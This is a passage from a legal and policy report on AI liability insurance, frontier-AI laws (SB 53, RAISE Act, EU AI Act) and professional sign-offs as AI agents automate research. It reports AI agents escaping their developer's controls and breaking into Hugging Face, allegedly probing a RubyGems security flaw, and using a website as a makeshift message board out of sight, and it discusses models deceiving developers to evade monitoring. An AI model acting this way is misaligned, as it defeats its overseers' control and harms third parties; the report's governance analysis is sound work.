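| Shared payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million for each reactor | about $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurance worked after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return whatever they did not spend, and some did. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

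No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. The money would also arrive slowly, because owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year and collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the Act a subsidy, while supporters say victims can count on money that ordinary lawsuits might not produce.

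The nuclear industry also polices itself. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Utilities must join the institute to belong to the industry's own insurer. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

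### What AI companies could copy

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Trout would apply the nuclear model only to events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses.

| Part of the model | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The operator pays without proof of fault, and nobody else does | The developer of the frontier model pays | The developer may not be running the agent |
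| Compulsory insurance from one pool | Cover of $2 billion or more, from an insurer the developers own or a pool the government imposes | Insurers don't offer this much |
| Shared payments after an accident | Developers contribute to one another's losses | Five developers would owe $3 billion each to match the nuclear fund |
| A cap on liability | A limit well above what developers could pay themselves | It may protect the richest companies |
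| Congress decides what happens above the cap | The government acts as insurer of last resort | Taxpayers carry the largest risks |

The nuclear rules put liability on the company that runs the reactor. Trout would put it on the company that built the model, because users can do less to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous. When a developer runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in July 2026, these are the same company, so the nuclear approach fits automated AI research fairly well. It would work badly for something like the catalyst accident, because if only the model's supplier were liable, the chemical company would have less reason to test how the compound behaves when heated.

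A badly designed insurance requirement could achieve very little. Trout describes one that applies to many companies and everyday harms, requires only about $100 million of cover, and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. It also accepts "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. The largest AI companies would then insure themselves, and no outsider would examine their risks. Trout would prefer to require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from a financially strong insurer. If the developers failed to set up an insurer together, the government would force the insurance industry to form a pool.

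A single insurer has more reason to pay for safety research than competing insurers would, because no rival can use the results to win its customers. But under negligence, it could save money by keeping the industry's safety standards low, since courts often compare a defendant with its peers. Strict liability removes that incentive because the insurer pays whether or not the company met the standard.

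Weil thinks the cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is compensation, because a company that cannot owe more than the cap has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not how to make frontier AI safe. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap well above its assets doesn't weaken its incentive to prevent harm, especially if it must insure up to that amount. Which argument holds depends on the company's assets. A cap of $16 billion would hardly change the incentives of a start-up with $2 billion, but it would protect Alphabet, which has hundreds of billions in net assets.

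### Insurers and lawmakers in 2026

*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in the Hindustan Times, reports that some large AI companies want to buy billions of dollars of cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said of such a policy, "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, one-fortieth of Trout's minimum.

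Most insured AI risks are covered by ordinary business policies that do not mention AI, and insurers have begun to exclude those risks. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes standard exclusions for generative AI that appeared in January 2026 and an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley for any claim arising from the use or development of AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that such exclusions are a backward step and that it will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

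Some insurance policies have the same gap as negligence law. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a victim's cyber insurance will typically cover a break-in whether a person or a program carried it out. The company whose agent broke in may have more trouble claiming, because its cover for professional mistakes generally requires a wrongful act on its part. If the law made companies liable without fault, a policy that pays only for mistakes could leave them uninsured, so any compulsory policy would have to cover strict liability explicitly.

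A few insurers are writing policies for risks from AI agents. From January 2027, Cowbell plans to cover small and medium-sized American businesses when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without the required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Such coverage may help a company like the one that made the catalyst, but it will not insure a frontier developer against catastrophe.

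Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for AI developers to take reasonable precautions. Such a duty would be closer to negligence than to strict liability. The commerce secretary could demand proof of compliance and send in auditors, and states might lose the power to enforce some of their own AI laws. Reuters reported that the proposal was unlikely to become law. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for victims to sue AI developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

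*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In November, however, officials from its AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Under negligence, enforcing safety through liability conflicts with encouraging disclosure, because an honest report about missed warnings helps the people suing. Strict liability would reduce the conflict, because the company would owe compensation whatever the report revealed. Punitive damages could revive the conflict if courts used the report to show how close the company had come to a catastrophe.

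### Pricing a risk without a record

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are almost none for catastrophic AI accidents. Trout accepts that insurers will therefore find it hard to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. But they can require particular safeguards, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Crude prices may not make companies more careful, but they can discourage companies from running as many risky projects.

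Trout also cites cyber insurance, where insurers paid out only about a third of their premiums in claims in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion of insured losses that year. This is only partly reassuring, because cyber policies exclude or limit many of the worst losses, which Trout wants AI policies to cover. He finds that insurers price recognised risks fairly well but fail ruinously with risks they had not considered. AI systems that design other AI systems seem likely to create some risks that insurers have not considered.

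Losses may also happen at the same time, because different companies' AI systems may share similar weaknesses, as experts noted at a panel in Washington in October 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $100 million loss. The expected total is $100 million a year. If the accidents are independent, an insurer with $500 million could pay every claim in more than 99.9% of years. If all 100 companies depend on the same flawed model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all claim at once, and the insurer needs $10 billion to pay them.

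Shared payments after an accident can raise more money, but they help less when every contributor has had an accident too. The remaining option is to cap liability and make the government responsible for losses above the cap. Some industry officials have asked for a government backstop. Trout thinks the government could charge companies for this protection according to their risk, though it would have the same difficulty setting the price.

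### Who could still afford to build AI?

Strict liability might discourage useful research, but Weil argues that it would slow development only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want caution. When an AI system's benefits are much greater than its risks, Weil expects the developer and its customers to still want it after paying for the harm.

This argument is strongest when customers pay for most of the benefit. If a new drug or a mathematical proof helps millions of people who never pay the developer, the developer bears all the risk but receives only part of the gain. Trout uses these wider benefits to justify a cap that keeps premiums affordable.

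Premiums could still be high. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The owner of a site with one nuclear reactor pays about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.22%. Trout believes the leading AI companies could afford the higher price, but a new competitor might not.

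He would therefore apply the requirement only to frontier developers, or increase the required cover with a company's level of activity. Weil favours requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to an announcement of one of his talks (Harvard College, 2026). Both approaches would spare most small companies. A small company training a dangerous model would still have to pay. This is hard to avoid, because small companies are the most likely to be judgment-proof, and exempting them would encourage large companies to move their riskiest work into small subsidiaries.

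Developers could also move abroad. Weil notes that they could still be liable for injuries in countries with strict rules, but victims would struggle to collect from a developer with few assets there. He proposes treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments.

### Payment after the damage

Compensation cannot undo deaths, and nobody could sue after a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed everyone, so liability can help only by changing what companies do beforehand. An insurer could refuse cover until a developer fixed a known flaw, and punitive damages for near misses could make executives take a warning seriously. Both measures depend on somebody recognising the danger in time, which becomes harder if AI systems build their successors faster than people can study them.

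The legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung therefore think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees. He argues that liability acts directly on the risks developers impose on other people, and that developers know more about those risks than regulators do. But he accepts that if near misses prove rare, governments may have to approve AI systems in advance, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

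## Who is the developer, and when do duties begin, if AI systems build their successors?

Liability mostly takes effect after someone gets hurt. California, New York and the European Union also place duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models before anything goes wrong, such as assessing risks and publishing safety plans. If AI systems build their successors, regulators will usually know who owes these duties, because a company owns the computers and the models, but it will be harder to tell when the duties begin. Many start when a company plans a large training run, releases a model or discovers an accident. These events no longer have clear dates when agents retrain a model continuously and the company uses it internally for months before selling it.

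### Three laws and what sets them off

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The number of operations roughly indicates what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it in advance. A frontier developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

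New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the European market under their own name. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, because the Act presumes that these models pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. They don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

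| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision |
| Earliest trigger | Starting to train with the intention of reaching the threshold | The same | Knowing that the model will pass the threshold |
| Trigger for publishing a safety report | Supplying the model to a third party | The same | No direct equivalent; providers must assess risks throughout the model's life |
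| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Covered if the use counts as placing the model on the market |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | "Without undue delay" |
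| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion in Europe but only $1 million for a violation in California. Both American laws also reserve these fines for large developers, so a start-up with plenty of investors' money but no product could train a model above the threshold and ignore its basic duties without facing these fines.

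### The agents work for a company

An AI agent cannot be a developer under any of these laws. New York's definition of a "person" lists individuals, companies, partnerships and other non-governmental organisations, so if an agent designs and launches a training run, the developer is the company that runs the agent. Renting the agents from another firm would not change this in Europe, where the Commission says that a company is the provider if it has another company develop a model and then puts that model on the market.

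New York will also keep a list of large frontier developers. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, one of these developers must file a statement giving its business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts for officials. It must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. The contacts only have to receive inquiries, so they may know nothing about how AI agents trained the model, but the state can at least find the company.

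Under one clause in New York's law, nothing in the Act prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. The clause doesn't create a defence for a company that blames its AI agents. It leaves such arguments as strong or weak as they were before, and it doesn't affect California's ban on blaming the AI.

### Forty rounds of training

A hypothetical company trains a base model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its AI agents then put the model through forty more rounds of training, each using 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The agents choose the data and methods for each round and decide from the results whether to run another. The forty rounds add 8 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

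SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. After *n* rounds, the total is 3 × 10²⁵ + *n* × 2 × 10²⁴. It equals the threshold of 10²⁶ after 35 rounds and exceeds it in the 36th. If the law counted each round separately, it would never cover this model, because one round uses only 2% of the threshold.

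The cumulative count determines whether SB 53 covers the company, but the date coverage begins depends on what the company intended. If its executives approved all forty rounds at the outset, it was a frontier developer from the first day of training. If they approved only the base model and let the agents continue one round at a time, perhaps nobody intended to reach 10²⁶ until the thirty-fifth round was nearly over. An agent might have planned all forty rounds much earlier, but it is unclear, as it is under the anti-hacking laws, whether an agent's plan counts as its company's intention.

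The company could hardly fail to notice the threshold altogether. Under the Commission's guidelines, training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use. With chips that peak at 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed, one round would use 25,000 of them for about 45 hours, which somebody has to pay for. A legislature could therefore avoid the argument about intention by starting some duties when the running total reaches, say, 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which would happen after round 25.

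SB 53 already provides for revisions of this kind. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

The EU rules would apply much earlier, because the base model alone exceeds 10²⁵. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of knowing that it will. The guidelines expect providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run and to keep monitoring it throughout the model's life. A provider that left the planning to its AI agents would therefore struggle to excuse a late notification by saying that no employee had calculated the total.

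### When is it still the same model?

The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. The versions produced in all forty rounds would therefore legally count as one model, even though the final version had used 3.7 times as much computing power as the base.

This prevents the company from escaping its duties by calling every round a small new model, but no round automatically requires a new notification or decision. The provider must assess risks continuously and take more thorough measures before "key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". If agents choose each round based on the results of the last, the company may have to create such decision points, for example by requiring a person to approve every fifth round.

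The American laws raise a similar problem when models are released. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and large developers set their own criteria for what is substantial. Suppose a company sets the threshold at a 10% improvement on an index of abilities, and each round improves the model by 3%. If the company compares each version with the one before, it never has to report, although after forty rounds the model scores 3.3 times as high (1.03⁴⁰). It must report after the fourth round if it instead compares each version with the last one it reported on. This second method is better for public safety, but neither statute expressly requires it.

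An AI system could also build a successor by distillation, training a new model to imitate an existing one. When the Commission counts the computing power used for the new model, it excludes what was used for the older one. A distilled successor might therefore stay below the 10²⁵ threshold while keeping many of the abilities of a parent well above it. The Commission could still designate the successor as a systemic risk. It might also treat the successor as a continuation of the same model, since the guidelines mention distillation as one reason for interpreting "model" broadly.

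### Lessons that no human learnt

Another exclusion in the guidelines depends on people doing the research. Providers should generally count all the computing power that contributes to a model's abilities, but they need not count what they use on experiments that help "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory projects that lead to a more efficient training method.

Suppose a provider spends 5 × 10²⁴ operations on experiments and then 7 × 10²⁴ on training a model. If human researchers read the results and use them to plan the training, only the training counts, and the total of 7 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold for systemic risk. If agents read the results and plan the training themselves, no human learns anything from the experiments, so on a literal reading the experiments count too, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold.

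The provider could reply that the Commission wanted to separate knowledge from training, and that it doesn't matter who has the knowledge. That reading seems fair while agents write up their findings much as a scientist would, but less convincing if the experiments feed straight into an automated process that adjusts the model, because they then work much like training. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, and it will probably have to decide this point.

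### One firm's agents, another firm's model

The answers change if one company trains and publishes the base model and another company's agents run the forty rounds. The Commission treats the second company as a provider only if that company significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original computing power, which here is 10²⁵ operations.

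| Who runs the forty rounds | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the base model | Over the threshold in round 36 | The same provider and the same model throughout |
| One other company | The model passes the threshold in round 36, but this company used only 8 × 10²⁵ itself | It becomes a provider in round 6 |
| Forty other companies, one round each | The model passes the threshold, but none of the forty used more than 2 × 10²⁴ | None of them passes one third |

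If the second company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk instead. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the company would become a provider in round 2. It would then have to notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks of the modified model.

The table assumes that successive rounds by one company count together, which the guidelines do not say outright. But if each round counted separately, a company could avoid the rule by splitting its work into small pieces, so the Commission is unlikely to accept that reading.

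SB 53 is harder to apply. Its count of computing power includes the original training, so the finished model is a frontier model regardless of who modified it. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On a strict reading, neither company used 10²⁶ operations, so California would have a frontier model without a frontier developer. A court could instead attribute the whole total to the second company, since the law requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. It is unclear which reading would prevail.

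With forty companies, both systems have a gap even though every company is identifiable. Together the companies have changed the base model a great deal, but none changed it enough to become a provider under the one-third test. The original provider must keep assessing its own model, and publishing it as open source does not remove the duties that come with systemic risk, but the provider cannot control what people do with downloaded copies. The Commission may treat a smaller modification as significant, though someone would first have to tell it about the modification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) stresses that significance is a case-by-case judgment.

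These rules will not apply to most businesses. Companies that only use other firms' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under New York law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The chemical company in the catalyst case would have no duties under these laws for its compound search. It would probably still have none if its agents downloaded an open model and trained it on reaction data for a weekend.

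### Months of use before release

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes sharing a model mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. Under this definition, the roughly 30,000 agents working inside Anthropic in August 2026 would not count as a deployment. A company could use a model for a year to design its successors without having to publish a report on it.

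Both American laws partly make up for this with separate duties on internal use. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the plan must cover risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades its oversight. The developer must review its safeguards as part of any decision to use a model "extensively internally", and must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

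A fixed quarterly deadline suits automated research better than one tied to release, but in the invented example all forty rounds could fit into about 75 days, which is less than one quarter. The state might read about the base model in one summary and a model with 3.7 times the computing power in the next.

The developer must summarise "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that carries out few assessments has little to send. It must also follow its published plan, but it writes that plan itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules to answer opponents' concerns, and the state now receives only confidential summaries.

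European law covers some internal use because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that makes a bank's lending decisions would qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that only does AI research would. The Commission could argue that a company whose agents write most of its code and design its models can't provide its products without those agents. The company could answer that the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market. If the company is right, the rules would cover a commercial model but not the unreleased system that built it.

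### Crimes that no human committed

California and New York define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that evade the control of their developer or user. It also covers conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

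This wording avoids much of the difficulty with intent under the anti-hacking laws, because a company has to consider the risk of an autonomous cyberattack without asking whose intent was behind it. Some of the difficulty remains for murder and theft, which require a state of mind as well as an act. Someone has to decide what a human who did the same thing as the agent would have intended, and the agent's written reasoning could help with that.

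The reference to human oversight could also cause disputes. If an employee approved an agent's plan after glancing at a summary, the company might argue that the conduct was supervised and so fell outside this part of the definition. Regulators would have a good answer, because the definition refers to "meaningful" oversight, and the conduct might in any case count as evading control.

The definition determines which risks a developer must assess and which incidents it must report. It doesn't make anyone guilty of a crime or liable to a victim. Most reportable incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, because lawmakers narrowed several categories while considering the bill. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it, and must show a materially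 increased catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow these categories are. Nobody died, and no published figure suggests damage near $1 billion. California could require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, but that does not always involve deceiving anyone, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could argue either side. The state may therefore never receive official reports of the near misses that Weil wants courts to punish.

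### What counts as a serious incident in Europe?

Providers of systemic-risk models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Act defines the term for AI systems as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
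- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission's guidelines apply this list to general-purpose models and add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Their examples are cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's parameters, the numbers it learnt in training. A breach "related to the model" clearly includes an attack by outsiders on the provider's computers, but less clearly includes an attack by the model on someone else's computers, which is what happened to Hugging Face. The guidelines connect this part of the duty partly with the provider's obligation to protect its own model, which favours the narrower reading, and partly with its obligation to assess and reduce systemic risks, which favours the wider one.

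OpenAI reported the break-in, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says the Act may not have required the report. The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One source of doubt is that OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack. If the Act excludes research models that have not reached the market, a provider could argue that it need not report accidents involving only such models.

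OpenAI did not report some other incidents. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that the company had filed no formal report about its agents' activities on RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw there in May. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. The company had also filed no report about agents that used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

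A company that cannot establish what its agents did also cannot judge how serious it was. The narrow reading leaves regulators dependent on the company's judgment, while a very wide reading could overwhelm them with reports of minor events, such as an agent visiting the wrong website. The Commission can also request information itself. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first legally binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

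California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. If an automated monitor describes an incident in one of the many flags that nobody reads, it is unclear whether the company has discovered it. New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier, once the company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the company can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. A court would still have to decide whether a company has learned facts that only its software has recorded.

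### Assessments by the systems under assessment

None of these laws expressly requires a human to write the risk assessment. A company could have its latest model test the next one, interpret the results and draft the summary for the state. It could also have a model assess itself. If the model made a mistake or hid something, the document might meet every requirement about form and timing and still be wrong.

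SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Executives who believed what their AI system had written would probably have acted in good faith. Whether their statements were reasonable should depend on what they knew about the system's reliability. A company that had planted known faults and found that the system caught nearly all of them would have a much stronger case than one that merely found the system's reports persuasive.

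Large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part, but a company may answer that none did. The California Assembly committee records that lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that makes a similar complaint about Europe, where the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, including how much computing power they used. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a provider could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and stay under the threshold for systemic risk.

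People can also assess their own company too favourably, as METR found with Anthropic's August risk report. But METR could question Anthropic's employees. If agents had done the research and written the report, it would have had fewer people to question.

### Models that learn from their users

The forty rounds at least took place inside one company. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, considers what would happen if models kept learning while customers used them. He presents his argument as speculation. When he wrote in December 2025, no company had released a general-purpose model that could do this robustly.

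A model that keeps learning after release might acquire a dangerous ability it lacked at release. A threshold based on training would therefore become a worse guide to what the model can do, and tests done before release would go out of date. If every customer's copy developed differently, there would be at least as many models as customers. It is unclear whether SB 53's cumulative compute count would include this learning, since it covers modifications that "the developer applies" and a customer's use might not qualify.

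Control would also move away from the people who understand the model. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent, through use, gradually and accidentally teaches it to discriminate. The agent could not have been expected to detect the change, and the developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled the copy. Regulating whole companies instead of individual models would not fully solve this, because the model learned to discriminate after it left the developer.

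Regulators could monitor each copy, which would somewhat reduce customers' privacy, or restrict how developers allow their models to change. Both would be easier if developers kept hosting the models on their own computers, where they could record each update and reverse a bad one. If a model learnt on a customer's laptop, the developer's name would still be on the product, but the developer might not know what the model had learnt.

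## What becomes of licences and sign-offs that name a qualified person?

A company can meet its duties under the new AI laws without employing anyone who fully understands its models. Many older rules, by contrast, require a named person with the right training to take charge of the work or approve the result before a bridge goes up, a drug study counts as evidence or a batch of medicine leaves the factory.

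AI agents cannot hold any of these positions, so companies will keep employing people in them. The value of their approval depends on what the rule requires them to do. Someone who must take part in the work as it develops can approve only a limited amount of it. Someone who must make sure that a reliable system checks the work can approve much more, but the public learns less from that approval about any single design or batch.

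| Named person | Personal duty | What the approval means |
|---|---|---|
| Professional engineer (US states) | Direct the work as it develops, and understand it | The engineer was in charge of the design |
| Study director (US laboratory safety studies) | Approve the plan, and make sure that staff follow it and record the data properly | The director answers for the study and its report |
| Responsible official (US laboratories with dangerous pathogens) | Be on site, and make sure that the laboratory obeys the rules | The official approves no findings; the government clears each person who has access |
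| Qualified person (EU medicines) | Certify each batch before sale | The batch meets the law and the terms of its marketing authorisation |

### Two hundred designs and one seal

American states license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on plans for things such as bridges and water systems. In North Carolina, engineers may seal a document only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses them, explains in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) that they must have full professional knowledge of the work, examine it in progress as well as at the end, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. In a dispute, the engineer has to prove all this, according to the state transport department's training slides, *Ethics Program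 2026* (2026).

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied the idea to AI in an invented ethics case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An engineer whose mentor had retired used AI to draft a report on groundwater contamination and to design changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory look. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations. NSPE's ethics board decided that the engineer had kept control of the report but not of the plans.

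Reviewing the plans for longer might not have been enough. NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires engineers to be active "from conception to completion", and reviewing drawings only after someone else has prepared them does not qualify. Yet the board accepted a careful check of the finished draft report. Treating the report differently may be reasonable, because the engineer had observed the site for over a year and could tell whether the report was right. But this leaves unclear how early an engineer must get involved when an agent does the designing. The board compares AI with an intern, who needs guidelines and constraints at the start and whose proposals the engineer should then challenge.

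Suppose an engineer has 30 hours a week and needs three hours to examine one design. If agents produce 200 designs a week, the engineer can examine ten properly or spend nine minutes on each of the 200. If the designs are alternatives for one bridge, the engineer has to seal only the one that gets built, but should still understand why the agents rejected the rest. If they are for 200 different bridges, the company needs twenty engineers. North Carolina lets several professionals certify one piece of work if each notes which part is theirs, but together they still have the same amount of checking to do.

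The North Carolina board also expects engineers to be able to reproduce AI output without an AI program. This limits how difficult the designs can be more than how many an engineer can approve, because someone who could work out one of the 200 designs could work out the others, given time. On a strict reading, it would exclude a design that agents found by searching millions of shapes, even if ordinary software could confirm its strength in an afternoon. Requiring engineers to verify the design would suit that case better, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

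Other professional bodies have mostly applied their existing principles to AI. In 2025 NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, adopted a statement directing engineers to check AI output independently and to oversee and validate all critical processes. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to engineers in January in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), adding that it was not Idaho law. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has concluded that its current rules adequately cover AI software. PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "confident" as well as responsible use in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026).

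Neither NCEES nor the North Carolina board limits how many designs one engineer may seal. Both seem to assume an engineer who uses AI on a project, rather than one who receives finished projects from AI agents. Outsourcing may be a closer precedent for the second case. Florida's engineering board, FBPE, requires a Florida engineer to review, oversee and seal work even if an overseas office drafted it. But the overseas office employs people who can explain their choices to the engineer.

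The seal might not have prevented the catalyst accident, because many states exempt engineers from licensing when they work on their own employer's products and plant. Most American engineers have no licence.

### A study that redesigns itself

In the 1970s, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that some laboratories had invented or concealed results in animal safety tests. The agency responded with rules on "good laboratory practice" for the non-clinical safety studies that companies submit when they want to test a drug on people or sell it. Every study must have a director. Under section 58.33 of the regulations, the director is the "single point of study control" and is responsible for the study's technical conduct and for interpreting and reporting the results. FDA's *Organization & Personnel* presents the section alongside equivalents from other bodies.

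The director must make sure that staff record and verify all the data, including unexpected responses, and that they note unforeseen circumstances when they occur and correct them. Under the parallel rules of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the director accepts responsibility for the validity of the data by signing the final report. But the director does not have to read every measurement, which makes the role easier to combine with automation than the engineer's seal. The OECD rules already require directors to make sure that a study's computer systems are valid for their purpose.

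The Environmental Protection Agency's version for toxic substances is nearly identical (official text on eCFR). These rules exclude exploratory research, so they would not have covered the search for the catalyst. But if a reading like the one in test 311 had appeared in a toxicity study, the laboratory would have had to record it and deal with it at the time. An agent's guess that a sensor was faulty would be weak evidence that anyone had verified the data.

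*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a "self-driving laboratory" as one that chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set domain. Each result helps determine the next experiment. This fits awkwardly with the American rules, under which the director approves the protocol and signs every change to it. A director could approve a protocol that lets agents choose doses within stated limits, but would then be approving a way of choosing experiments rather than the experiments.

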